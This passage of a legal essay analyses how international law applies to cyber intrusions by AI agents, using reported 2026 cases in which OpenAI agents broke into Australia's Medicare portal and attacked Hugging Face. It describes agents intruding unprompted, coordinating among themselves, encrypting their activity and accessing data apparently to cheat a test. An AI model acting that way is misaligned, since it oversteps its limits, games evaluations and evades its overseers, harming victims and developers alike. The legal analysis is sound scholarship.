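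The *Bosnian Genocide* case is a precedent for requiring a state to act on risk alone. The court held that a state must act once it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. But that duty comes from the Genocide Convention, and the court said it was not laying down a general rule for every duty of prevention.

The Trail duty is more favourable on this point, because it requires a state to guard against dangerous activities before they cause damage. But the harm must be significant, and that would be difficult to show here. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened any patient's records, and Australia's own deputy prime minister described the impact as relatively minor.

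On the public facts, the United States probably did not breach either duty. Australia's claim under the Corfu Channel rule would fail mainly for lack of knowledge, and its claim under the Trail rule for lack of serious harm. The conclusion is the same if due diligence isn't binding in cyberspace, because neither duty would then apply.

Suppose that in 2027 another American company's agent breaks into a hospital network in Melbourne and shuts down its appointments and laboratory systems for two days. The harm would be serious, and by then US officials would have known for months that American companies' agents had broken into systems abroad without being told to. If the US government had done nothing to reduce the risk, Australia would have a respectable claim. That claim would still depend on two disputed premises, that the duty binds the United States in cyberspace and that knowing about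 a general risk is enough to trigger it.

### What reasonable measures would look like

Norway describes the standard for this duty as conduct proportional to the risk, and Austria as what one would expect of an average "good government", so the duty would not require Washington to guarantee that no agent ever escapes. A reasonable government might require companies that test agents on hacking tasks, or give experimental models access to the web, to isolate the most dangerous tests, monitor their agents and report any escape quickly. Just Security recommends similar measures, including limits on what an agent can reach and human oversight of high-stakes decisions, but as good policy rather than existing legal requirements.

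Okwori goes further and argues that due diligence should include a duty to monitor networks, because a state is unlikely to prevent harm it doesn't look for. Most governments that accept due diligence reject general monitoring, and Okwori acknowledges the concerns about privacy and states' capacity. These concerns are much less serious for agents under test. A government could require the developer to check its own agents' activity at its own expense and report the findings to officials, which would not require the government to read anyone's emails.

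After an intrusion, the obvious measures are to preserve the logs, help the victim trace what happened and make sure the warning reaches someone who will read it. Costa Rica suggests that states set up national points of contact, and one would have been useful here. OpenAI sent its notice to a public inbox, although a directory cited by Stone puts the company's Australian workforce at about 75. Stone adds that OpenAI had hired a lobbying firm with four registered lobbyists. US officials could also have telephoned their Australian counterparts.

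A government could take all of these steps and an agent could still break in abroad. The government would have met its duty of due diligence, so the victim would have no claim against it. The victim would bear the loss unless some country's civil law allowed them to recover it from the company.

### The treaty on falling satellites

States faced a similar problem with space objects and dealt with it by treaty. A satellite can fall on a country that had no part in launching it, and the victim probably cannot prove that an engineer on another continent was careless. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state is responsible for its national activities in space even when a private company carries them out, and it must authorise and continually supervise that company. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 made the launching state absolutely liable for damage on the Earth's surface, so the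 victim does not have to prove carelessness or knowledge. A launching state is one that launches an object, arranges for someone else to launch it, or provides the territory or facility for the launch.

On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a large area. The search and clean-up cost almost C$14 million. A year later Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out costs it would have had anyway, such as the salaries of existing staff. It relied on the convention and on general international law, and complained that the Soviet Union had not warned it that the satellite was about to come down. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. It did not admit liability in the settlement, which did not mention the convention.

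Canada recovered just under half of its claim and about a fifth of its costs. That is modest for a treaty with such a strict rule, but without the rule Canada would have had to argue that Soviet engineers had been negligent, when almost all the evidence was in the Soviet Union.

Parts of this arrangement would suit AI agents well. If a state were liable without fault for certain intrusions by its companies' agents, Australia would not need to prove what anyone in Washington knew or what OpenAI's staff should have foreseen. It could also claim from another government instead of suing a foreign company. Having to pay would give the liable state good reason to supervise its developers and require them to carry insurance or reimburse it. A launching state can escape liability to the extent that the claimant's gross negligence caused the damage. Under a similar rule for AI agents, a government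 that left a server open to anyone might lose part of its compensation.

But the definition of damage would have to change. The convention covers death, injury, and damage to health or property. Canada argued that radioactive debris had made land unfit for use, which brought the clean-up within the definition. Copied files and a week of investigation by security staff don't fit that definition well. Australia would also need to know its losses. When Stone asked what the response to the Medicare intrusion had cost in staff time and outside help, nobody in the government could say.

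An agent is harder to trace to one state than a space object is. Launches are few and visible, and states register what they put into orbit. An agent, however, might use a model trained in the United States, run on a server in Ireland and follow instructions from a user in Brazil. The convention allows for several launching states and makes each liable to the victim for the whole amount, but governments would have to decide which of these links count. If anyone can download and run the model, it might be impossible to identify the countries involved.

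A narrower treaty would avoid much of this. It could be limited to agents that a developer runs itself during training and testing, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, because the company, its country and its logs are all known in such cases. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has not yet accepted even a general duty to take reasonable care.

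## How serious must an intrusion be to break international law?

Even if Australia could prove that a state was responsible for an agent's intrusion, it would still have to show that the intrusion was serious enough to break a rule. International law has no general offence of hacking, but it has several rules that a cyber operation might break. Each has its own threshold, which is the kind or degree of effect an act must have to breach the rule.

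The main rules, from the lowest threshold of seriousness to the highest, concern sovereignty, intervention, the use of force and armed attack. They apply between states, although NATO CCDCOE's *Scenario 01* records some disagreement about whether private hackers can violate sovereignty on their own.

### Sovereignty

A state has supreme authority within its territory, so other states may not send police officers or military aircraft there without its consent. In a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's book, Michael Schmitt describes two ways a cyber operation can violate this authority.

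One way a state can violate another state's sovereignty is to cause enough harm on its territory, whether the affected computers belong to the government or to a business. In 2012, an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco affected 35,000 computers, and the company had to replace hard drives. In Schmitt's view, if a foreign state was behind the attack, it violated Saudi sovereignty because the computers needed physical repairs.

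The other way is to interfere with something only a government may do, such as collecting taxes or running an election, or to do it in the government's place. This requires no damage. If French police sent an AI agent into a server in Brazil to collect evidence without Brazil's permission, they would be enforcing the law on Brazilian territory, even if the server kept working.

Governments disagree most about intrusions that do little harm. France said in 2019 that any cyberattack by another state on French digital systems violates its sovereignty. Samuli Haataja's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Australian Army Research Centre) describes Iran's position as similar. New Zealand says that an unauthorised intrusion does not always violate sovereignty, even if it has some effect on another state's territory. In a 2021 statement reproduced by NATO CCDCOE,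 Norway said that whether an operation violates sovereignty depends on its nature, the scale of the intrusion and its consequences.

The United Kingdom denies that there is a threshold of seriousness above which a cyber intrusion breaks international law simply by violating sovereignty. In a May 2018 speech at Chatham House, a London think tank, its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, called sovereignty fundamental to the international system. But he did not think it implied a specific ban on cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. On this view, a state that hacks another breaks international law only if it coerces the other state, uses force or breaches some other specific rule.

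Whether an intrusion breaks international law affects how the victim state may respond. Any state can react to an unfriendly act with lawful measures, such as expelling diplomats. But it may take countermeasures, which would otherwise be illegal, only against a state that has broken international law. Countermeasures need not be cyber operations. They must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must aim to end the breach or obtain reparation, not to punish.

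If a foreign intelligence agency copied files from a French ministry, France could claim the right to take countermeasures. Britain could not claim that right if its own ministry's files were copied, unless the operation broke another rule. But Britain can copy files from foreign ministries without breaking international law as it understands it. France's rule seems to forbid its own intelligence agencies from doing this, and Schmitt suspects that other states may hesitate to adopt the rule for fear of restricting their own operations.

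Few states share Britain's view. Brazil and most of the NATO members that have taken a position treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can break. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which summarises a 2026 survey, counts positions covering 27 of the 32 members, though ten of these are covered only by the European Union's joint declaration. A 2017 US Defense Department memorandum took a view similar to Britain's. Haataja writes that the United States has since abandoned it, while ComplexDiscovery still reports some American support.

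The dispute can matter less in particular cases than it seems to. Suppose US intelligence officers had sent the agent into Australia's Medicare portal. There is no public sign that the agent disrupted Medicare. The United States would have violated Australia's sovereignty under the French rule, but not under the British view. New Zealand accepts that sovereignty is a rule, but would probably reach the same result as Britain.

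### Intervention

All the governments in this dispute accept the non-intervention rule, which bars a state from coercing another in matters that international law leaves the other state free to decide, such as its political system, economy or foreign policy. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice described coercion as the essence of a prohibited intervention.

Elections are the standard example. Schmitt doubts that a state is using coercion when its agents spread false stories about a candidate, because the stories may influence voters but they can still choose whom to vote for. If the state changes the vote count or disables the voting machines, it takes that choice away. ComplexDiscovery reports that NATO members broadly agree that election interference can break the rule.

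The meaning of coercion is less settled. Most of the Tallinn Manual experts thought it meant forcing a state to act, or not to act, against its will. A minority thought depriving the state of control over the matter was enough, and Australia has adopted similar wording. Suppose a foreign agency secretly disables a government's vaccination database and makes no demands. The government has lost control of part of its health policy, which meets the broader definition, but it is hard to say what it has been forced to do, as the narrower one requires.

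The attacker's purpose is crucial on either definition. Schmitt imagines a state that uses ransomware to shut down another country's only international port. The attack is intervention if the state wants to force the country to change its trade policy, but not if it just wants money. The computers are locked either way, so the port's engineers could not tell from the damage alone whether the attacker had broken the rule against intervention.

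The victim of an intervention may take countermeasures, as may the victim of a violation of sovereignty. The British government can therefore take them against a state that tampers with its elections, even though it rejects the lower threshold.

### Force and armed attack

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, whatever weapon they use. Many governments decide whether a cyber operation counts as force by comparing its "scale and effects" with those of a conventional attack. As International Law Blog notes, the phrase comes from the *Nicaragua* judgment, where the judges used it to define an armed attack. Governments have since applied it to the use of force, which has a lower threshold.

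Stuxnet is the best-known example near this threshold. Haataja says lawyers generally regard it as a use of force because it physically damaged Iran's centrifuges. It was probably also an intervention, since its makers meant to stop Iran from running its enrichment programme as it chose.

A cyber operation may violate the prohibition on the use of force without causing physical damage. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) finds that a growing number of governments would apply the prohibition to operations that disable networks or delete data, if the effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. Norway would also apply it to digital sabotage that destabilises a country's banking system. Buchan thinks this extends the prohibition too far, because its purpose is to prevent violence.

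Entering another state's territory or computers is not in itself a use of force. In 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, the UN Security Council rejected a Soviet resolution that would have condemned the flights as aggression. Buchan applies the same reasoning to malicious software that a state plants abroad and leaves inactive. Planting it in a power grid isn't a use of force, although it might be an unlawful threat.

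An armed attack is the gravest form of force. It gives the victim a right to use force in self-defence, which could mean missiles or a cyber operation, as long as the response is necessary and proportionate. New Zealand gives the example of an operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling system and causes serious damage and deaths. The United Kingdom has mentioned hackers who bring down a passenger plane by disabling air traffic control.

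Most states think a use of force can fall short of an armed attack. A state that suffers this lesser kind of force can complain to the Security Council or take peaceful countermeasures, but it may not fight back. The United States rejects the distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful force. On that view, if Stuxnet was an unlawful use of force and the United States helped to make it, as the *New York Times* reported, then Iran had a right to use force to stop it.

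### Why most operations fall below the agreed thresholds

Few cyber operations resemble Stuxnet. Far more copy information, and international law generally permits espionage in peacetime. The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude is a typical example. Even if China was responsible, a lawyer arguing that the campaign was illegal would probably have to rely on the French view of sovereignty or a special rule, such as the one that protects diplomats' correspondence.

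ComplexDiscovery's summary finds that most NATO members would call substantial physical harm a breach of sovereignty, but would not say so of negligible effects. They judge cases in between individually. States thus agree that an intrusion breaches sovereignty if it blows up a power station, and that it doesn't if it only steals a password that no one has used. They don't agree about an intrusion that shuts down a ministry's computers for a day.

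Lawfare argues that rules that depend on harmful effects or coercion leave AI developers' systems exposed to theft. A foreign government could copy a company's most advanced model, worth billions of dollars, without damaging any machines or coercing anyone.

### Many small intrusions

An AI agent can attempt many intrusions quickly, and a government can run many agents at once. Suppose a foreign agency sends thousands of agents to test the defences of a country's clinics, and each clinic loses its booking system for ten minutes. No single disruption would come close to a use of force, but together they might cancel tens of thousands of appointments.

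International law sometimes allows a series of incidents to be assessed together. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice considered whether a series of attacks on ships amounted to an armed attack on the United States. It found that they did not, "even taken cumulatively", which implies that a worse series might have. The Tallinn Manual experts would combine smaller cyber incidents if they are related and come from the same attacker or attackers working together. France takes a similar position.

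The clinics are a fairly easy case, because one agency launched all the agents for one purpose. The total effect matters, so the agency could not escape responsibility by keeping each disruption short. Duration could matter too, since the African Union lists it, along with the targets and the extent of the damage, among the factors for deciding whether a cyber operation is serious enough to be a use of force.

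It is harder to decide whether to count incidents together when several agencies of one state use AI agents for unrelated tasks and each accidentally causes a few disruptions. The incidents may have nothing in common except the state behind them. A victim that combined them could present an ordinary run of accidents as an armed attack and claim the right to respond with force. This is a good reason to require some connection between the incidents, though that requirement can make a rule about effects depend partly on purpose.

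Agents might even connect their attacks themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through their own message board. If a state's agents did this, their attacks would be coordinated even though no official had planned them. The state would struggle to argue that the attacks were separate incidents, since it had launched all the agents. But no court has decided such a case.

Adding up the effects of lawful espionage cannot turn it into a use of force. If an agent copies files from 5,000 offices and damages nothing, there are no forcible effects to add. The copying is also not an intervention, however many offices are involved, unless someone means to coerce the victim.

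### Can an accident break the rules?

Whether an accident breaks international law depends on whether the rule requires intent. The Tallinn Manual experts agreed that a state can violate sovereignty by causing effects it did not intend. If a government agent maps a foreign network and unexpectedly destroys some equipment, the state has still broken the rule. Non-intervention is different because it requires coercion, and a state can hardly coerce another by mistake.

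Scholars disagree about whether a use of force requires intent. Haataja thinks it does not, and gives the example of a version of Stuxnet that learns its own methods. Its operators tell it to disrupt the centrifuges at Natanz, but it also causes serious physical damage in another country. On Haataja's view, this is a use of force against that country too. It is not an intervention there, because the operators never meant to coerce its government.

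Buchan reports that most scholars who write about the use of force require intent. One of them is Olivier Corten, whom Haataja cites for the opposite view. Buchan nevertheless agrees with Haataja that intent should not be necessary, but he would hold a state responsible only for effects that a reasonable state would have expected.

The older evidence that a state can break the ban on force unintentionally is thin. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because they were using an outdated map. China called the bombing a breach of international law "whether deliberate or not", and Buchan infers that China had the ban on force in mind. But China never expressly accused the United States of breaking that ban. Recent statements about cyber operations are better evidence. Australia and New Zealand count effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", which suggests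 that a state does not have to intend them.

Buchan's test would be demanding for agents, because Buchan would treat almost any damage as foreseeable if a state released an agent without adequate testing. In one of the article's examples, a state sends software to copy data, but the software decides to delete the data or shut down networks instead. Buchan believed that technology at the time could not yet do this. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that this belief is out of date.

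The results for a state's own agent would be roughly as follows, if no one intended the harm.

| What the agent does | Violation of sovereignty? | Intervention? | Use of force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a ministry's files | Yes for France, probably not for New Zealand, no for the United Kingdom | No | No |
| Permanently disables a hospital's computers | Yes for most states, no for the United Kingdom | No | Disputed |
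| Disables a reactor's cooling system and kills workers | Yes for most states, no for the United Kingdom | No | Yes for Haataja; for Buchan, only if a reasonable state would have expected it |

An honest mistake might still excuse a state. The Tallinn Manual experts would excuse a state that reasonably but wrongly believed it had to defend itself against an armed attack, but most of them would not excuse one that took countermeasures against the wrong country. Schmitt would generally hold states responsible for their mistakes. He argues that this is especially fair with autonomous systems, because a state that gives up control over an operation should bear the risk instead of leaving it to an innocent victim.

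This matters most for automatic defences. Haataja describes an imaginary system, Chaos, that protects a country's networks and can disrupt the foreign computers that attack them. To act lawfully in self-defence, Chaos would have to identify the responsible state, decide whether the attack was grave enough, rule out peaceful alternatives and choose a proportionate response. Some of these judgments depend on politics, such as whether the two governments are already close to war. If Chaos gets them wrong, its owner may have committed an unlawful use of force before any official knows about the attack.

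Haataja concludes that autonomy makes violations more likely but raises no new core legal issues, because the effects matter more than the technology behind them. The legal conclusion seems right for a state's own agents, but Haataja is too optimistic in saying that states generally know in advance what their offensive tools will do. That assumption fits a program like Stuxnet, which its makers built for a particular set of machines, much better than it fits a general-purpose agent, which may choose a target its operators have never heard of.

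### Damage to data alone

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. It made the data on infected computers unreadable, and the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 machines. The British and American governments blamed the Russian military. Most of the computers were physically intact, so lawyers would find it hard to call NotPetya a use of force if they require physical damage, and much easier if they accept loss of function.

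Agents make this kind of damage more likely, because they work mainly with files and software. An agent that corrupts a hospital's records may do more harm than one that breaks a server, which the hospital can replace.

The problem is more serious in wartime. Humanitarian law forbids armies to direct attacks at civilian objects. An "attack" here means any act of violence against an adversary, however small, unlike the "armed attack" that justifies self-defence. But the treaty that defines the term dates from 1977, and states still disagree about whether deleting data is violence and whether data is an object. If data isn't an object, an army might erase a country's pension records without breaking the main rules on targeting.

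The Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), by Rain Liivoja, arranges competing views of what counts as a cyber attack from narrowest to broadest. On the narrowest view that anyone openly supports, a cyber operation is an attack only if one could reasonably expect it to injure people or damage physical objects. Some would add operations that force the victim to replace parts, and others would include any that disable a system. The broadest view also covers corrupting or destroying data, even if the system keeps working. Several states have recently adopted the broadest view, while Ukraine has chosen a position near the narrow end.

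These disputes are about effects, so an army's good intentions would not settle them. An accident could still fall outside the definition if no one could reasonably have expected the damage. For an agent with access to civilian records, whether anyone could reasonably have expected the damage would depend largely on how well the army had tested the agent.

Rewriting the treaty would be the clearest solution, but Liivoja considers this unrealistic for now. A broad rule would also need a limit, since almost every cyber operation changes data somewhere. The most promising limit is based on what the data does. At a workshop in Singapore in April 2026, Thanapat Chatinakrob proposed protecting data that performs the same role as physical infrastructure. This would cover the software settings that keep a power station running, and probably a hospital's patient records, but not a soldier's holiday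 photographs.

### A difference of degree or of kind?

The Singapore workshop was part of a project to write a manual on AI in warfare, modelled on the Tallinn Manuals. The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, leads the project, which should continue into 2027. Participants at two earlier meetings had discussed whether AI changes the law of cyber operations.

Experts at a September 2025 panel concluded that AI may not change how the law of armed conflict applies, but that it makes states' duties more complex, according to the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). In their view, whether an operation is an attack depends on its consequences, so the use of AI may be irrelevant. They also thought that states relying on AI must plan earlier and more carefully for its errors.

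Participants at a workshop that November, organised by West Point's Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy, were more divided. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), some argued that AI makes cyber operations larger, easier to carry out and harder to detect, but does not produce new kinds of effect. Others warned that the number of attacks could soon exceed what states can defend against, and that lawyers should revisit their conclusions as the technology develops. Overall, the workshop concluded that existing legal regimes still apply. Participants remained divided on data, and many doubted that a commander could know enough about an AI system to judge whether relying on it was reasonable.

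NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop Event Report* (2026) describes a "central tension" at a workshop in Singapore between those who find existing law sufficient and those who think the scale, speed and autonomy of AI expose gaps. Paul Lie, a lawyer at Singapore's defence ministry who spoke in a personal capacity, thought the difficulty was in applying the law rather than finding the right law. Samuel White pointed to a more specific gap. If, in peacetime, a state secretly corrupts the data that another state uses to train a military AI system, the rules on sovereignty, intervention and force give only partial guidance, and the system might not fail until a war years later.

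The participants at all three meetings were mostly concerned with armed forces and war, and they met before the attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare intrusion. Their agreement is good evidence that a state cannot avoid the existing rules by using an agent, but much weaker evidence that those rules are adequate in peacetime. In peacetime, an agent is more likely to copy files or interrupt a service than to destroy anything, and states disagree most about how serious an intrusion must be to break the law.

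## Has state practice made the rules clear?

A vague rule of customary international law becomes precise only when states act on it and give the law as their reason. In the 1950s, for example, each state had sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, but no rule specified how high that airspace went. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which passed over many countries without their permission, and their governments did not protest. By contrast, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and complained to the UN Security Council. Lawyers could tell from conduct like this that satellites may cross other countries without permission and that aircraft may not. States have still not agreed on the altitude at which airspace ends.

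Cyber operations produce much less practice that a lawyer can use. Most of them are secret. An intelligence agency that hacks a foreign ministry does not explain why it thinks the law allows this, so other governments have no legal claim to accept or reject. Lawyers therefore rely mainly on what governments say after someone exposes an operation, and on what they publish about the law in general.

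### What governments said after major attacks

*A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (Efrony and Shany, 2018) examines whether governments behaved as if they accepted the rules in the Tallinn Manuals. It studies eleven cyber operations that took place after the first manual appeared in 2013, including the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the 2016 theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack.

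"A Rule Book on the Shelf?" (Efrony and Shany, 2018) found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn Manuals' rules, and found some governments much less interested than others in making the law more certain. States treated international law as optional. They often responded to cyberattacks outside any legal framework, and they enforced the rules more strictly in some cases than in others.

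The American reactions to two of these attacks are typical. President Barack Obama blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony but called it "cybervandalism", which is not a category in international law. After the theft of the emails, he expelled 35 Russian officials and accused Russia of violating "established international norms of behavior". He did not name a legal rule that Russia had broken and didn't need to, because a state may expel foreign diplomats whenever it likes.

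The study probably makes states look less law-abiding than they are. When a government decides not to attack a hospital because the law forbids it, there is no incident to study. The study's eleven prominent attacks are good evidence of how governments talk when something has gone wrong, but not of how often the law restrains them.

Efrony and Shany also thought that states might look more favourably on the rules as they increasingly needed to respond to attacks together. In February 2020 Georgia, Britain, the United States and other countries jointly blamed Russian military intelligence for an attack that had taken down thousands of Georgian websites. Georgia's foreign ministry said the attack infringed the country's sovereignty. Britain, which doesn't accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break, called the attack "totally unacceptable". The two governments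 agreed that Russia was responsible, but not that it had broken a particular rule.

France is a more surprising case, because the view of sovereignty it announced in 2019 is one of the strictest any state has published. In April 2025 it blamed Russian military intelligence for a series of attacks on French organisations. It did not rely on its own sovereignty rule, and instead made the weaker accusation that the attacks were contrary to the UN's voluntary norms of responsible behaviour.

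### What governments have published

Governments have been more willing to write about the law when they are not accusing anyone. According to Gronke and Steinbrecher, 23 states had published national positions when the second UN working group began its discussions in December 2021. Fifteen of these are in the UN General Assembly's *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021). Twelve more states published positions before the group finished in July 2025, and Belgium and Slovenia have done so since, bringing the total to 37. A lawyer who helped write a handbook on drafting such positions told the Council of Europe's legal advisers that there were 35, which matches the total without Belgium and Slovenia.

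The common positions add many more states. The African Union adopted one for its 55 members in January 2024, and the European Union adopted one for its 27 members that November. Fifteen EU members also have their own position, but Kenya is the only African Union member that does. The list therefore comes to 103 states, but 66 of them, almost two-thirds, have not published a position of their own.

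India, Indonesia and Mexico have neither kind of position. For some other states, the answer depends on what counts as a position. ComplexDiscovery lists Montenegro among five NATO members that have published nothing, but EU Cyber Direct notes that it has formally aligned itself with an EU statement on the subject at the UN.

The agreement in these documents goes beyond the claim that international law applies. Most states accept that the bans on force and intervention, and the duty to settle disputes peacefully, apply to cyber operations. In July 2025 the UN working group agreed that an operation too mild to count as a use of force may still be contrary to other principles, such as sovereignty or non-intervention. Britain and France disagree about what sovereignty forbids, but both could accept this sentence because of the word "may".

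Other governments' positions commit them to very little. EU Cyber Direct says China accepts the main principles of the UN Charter but is reluctant to say precisely how existing law applies. China says the details of self-defence, state responsibility and humanitarian law remain unclear without an international consensus.

Few of the positions help much with a private company's agent, because governments wrote them about what states do. The African Union's position, as reproduced in CCDCOE's *Applicability of international law*, comes closer than most. It says that states must "combat malicious and criminal cyber operations by non-State actors". A company is a non-state actor, so an African government could cite this passage after an intrusion like the one in Australia. But "malicious" and "criminal" both suggest an intent to do wrong, which is missing when an agent breaks in unprompted.

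### Do published positions count as practice?

CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* describes the positions that Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea released in 2025 as adding to a growing body of state practice. Lawyers generally treat official statements as a form of practice, and the same statement can also be evidence of *opinio juris*. A government that publishes a careful legal paper has at least told others what to expect from it.

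However, a government risks much less by making a general statement than by accusing another state. A country can announce that any foreign intrusion into its ministries' networks is unlawful without offending anyone. If it later catches an ally hacking its tax office and repeats the claim, it risks the alliance and may have to explain why its own spies do the same thing. A legal view that a government maintains despite those risks is stronger evidence of what it believes the law to be.

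Supporters of national positions can point to progress. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, told the July 2026 meeting of the UN's new mechanism that more and more states had put forward positions, and presented the EU's own as a contribution to a common understanding. According to the UN transcript, a delegate said that training programmes had enabled more states to take part in the legal discussions. Czechia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have also updated their positions, and China published additional views on sovereignty in 2021.

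This progress only partly updates Efrony and Shany's findings. Lawyers now know far more about what governments think the law is, and can no longer assume the Tallinn Manuals are the only detailed guide. But Efrony and Shany studied what states did after real attacks, and a count of published papers can't show whether that has changed. The French statement of 2025 suggests it has not changed much. Better evidence of change would be a government citing its own published position against a named state after an attack, with other governments endorsing the legal claim as well as the blame.

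### Why governments say so little

States stay silent partly because it is hard to prove an accusation without exposing intelligence sources. A government that accuses another of breaking the law can expect demands for proof, even if it has no legal duty to publish its evidence. It avoids some of that pressure by calling the conduct irresponsible rather than illegal.

Governments also want to remain free to carry out cyber operations of their own. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had stolen the personnel records of more than 20 million people from a federal agency. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect. He said one had to "kind of salute the Chinese", and that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same. Calling the theft illegal would have meant condemning an operation that his own government was willing to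 carry out.

A legal claim can also become a precedent that others use against the government that made it. At the UN, Israel urged caution about using the working group's reports to settle whether sovereignty is a rule that a cyber operation can break. A more immediate risk is that a leader who calls a cyber operation an armed attack will face pressure to respond with force. Obama's description of the Sony attack avoided that pressure.

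Many smaller states, like Kiribati, lack the staff to say more. Writing a position takes lawyers who understand both international law and computer networks, and several ministries usually have to agree on the text. *A Compendium of Good Practices* (2024), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), collects advice from governments that have already written one, and the EU supports training for others.

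Events can overcome these obstacles by forcing a government to decide how it interprets a legal rule. *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, an article in the Texas Law Review, calls such events "interpretation catalysts" and argues that they also influence what the government decides, and often the resulting law. For example, government lawyers in a lawsuit have to defend something that officials have already done, while the same lawyers commenting on a draft of the Tallinn Manual could consider the rule without having to defend past conduct.

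The 2026 break-ins could have been a catalyst of this kind for AI agents. An agent had entered a government's server from abroad, the government knew which company was responsible, and the company admitted it. Technical attribution has been this easy for few victims of cyber operations.

### What governments did after the agents' break-ins

Albanese announced the Medicare intrusion in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. Hall reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had addressed the Security Council earlier that day, along with other technology leaders worried about the pace of AI development. This would have been an unusually good occasion for Australia to present the intrusion as a matter of international law, if it had wanted to.

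Albanese treated the incident as a matter between Australia and a company. According to the Prime Minister's published transcript, he called it "obviously unacceptable" and said he had told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern". His opening statement dealt with possible criminal offences, the police, parliament and the government's planned AI legislation. He did not mention international law, Australia's sovereignty or any duty of the US government. He named six bodies to the taskforce that would review the incident, including his own department and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber intelligence, but not the foreign ministry.

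He also promised "legal consequences", Hall reports, without specifying them. The steps that followed were domestic. In October a parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI, which admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a requirement that AI companies report hacks.

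The United States was both the company's home and a target. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to break into the US Education Department's website. They quote no American official on the Australian case, and neither they nor Hall mention an Australian complaint against the United States. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is a domestic claim against an American company, so it doesn't show what any government thinks international law requires.

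Most of the language of international law has come from commentators outside government, such as van Benthem and the Lowy Institute. Scholars and think tanks can influence how governments see a problem, but their views are not state practice.

### Why silence proves little

A state can have many reasons for not making a claim, so Australia's failure to make one does not show that it thinks international law does not cover a company's agent. In the 1927 case about the French and Turkish ships, France argued that states rarely prosecuted foreign sailors after collisions on the high seas. The judges replied that this would show only that states had often chosen not to prosecute, not that they felt a duty to refrain.

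Under a similar test that the International Law Commission adopted in 2018, a state's failure to react may be evidence that it accepts a practice as law, but only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The Sputnik case met both conditions. Governments knew that the satellite was overhead and who had launched it, and any government that claimed the space above its territory had an obvious reason to object.

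The Medicare case is much less clear. Australia could have reacted once it knew, but the United States had not claimed any right that Australia needed to reject. No American official had said that companies may let their agents enter foreign servers, or that the US government owes the victims nothing, so Australia's silence can hardly count as acceptance of either position.

There are also simpler explanations. The US government had probably not broken any rule, the damage was modest, and Australia and the United States are close allies. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, told Hall that Australia wants OpenAI to operate there, so the two should be able to work things out. Australia had more to gain from the company's cooperation and logs than from a dispute with the United States. Officials may also have raised the matter privately.

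States' silence could become better evidence over time. Suppose AI agents from companies in several countries break into foreign government systems every few months for ten years. If the victims always pursue the company and never the state where it is based, even when the harm is serious and the states are rivals, it will look increasingly as if they don't think that state owes them anything. A few months of reactions, mostly from one government dealing with an ally, are far too little to show this.

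### If the agent had come from China

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company's model had carried out the attack, and wrote, "This would be an international crisis." If governments would call the attack illegal when the company is Chinese but not when it is American, they are not applying a common rule.

The scenario is close to what Hugging Face first suspected. Open Forum's *Running amok* reports that the company took the intrusion for a deliberate attack by a leading AI developer, presumably a Chinese one. A discussion on Tech Policy Press notes the irony that Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to help fend off the attack by deciphering what OpenAI's agents had encrypted.

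The legal analysis would change very little if the company were Chinese. Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier quotes, covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test they were trying to cheat. The attack was not a use of force, and nobody was trying to coerce the United States. It would have been China's act only if Chinese officials had instructed, directed or controlled it. The United States could argue that China had failed in its duty of due diligence, but it would first have to accept that such a duty binds states in cyberspace, which it has so far declined to do.

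A harsher reaction to a Chinese company would not necessarily be a double standard. OpenAI searched its records, admitted what had happened and let outside investigators read its agents' reasoning. If a Chinese company denied everything and its government refused to help, American officials would have good reason to suspect a deliberate attack. They would be applying the same rule to weaker evidence of an accident. A fair test of Schneier's point would require a Chinese company as open as OpenAI eventually was.

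Even with such a company, the political reaction would probably be much stronger than the reaction to OpenAI, but lawyers might still learn very little from it. The United States did not make a legal claim in 2015, when it suspected the Chinese government itself of stealing its personnel records. It could respond to an escaped Chinese agent with sanctions, trade restrictions and angry speeches without saying which rule China had broken.

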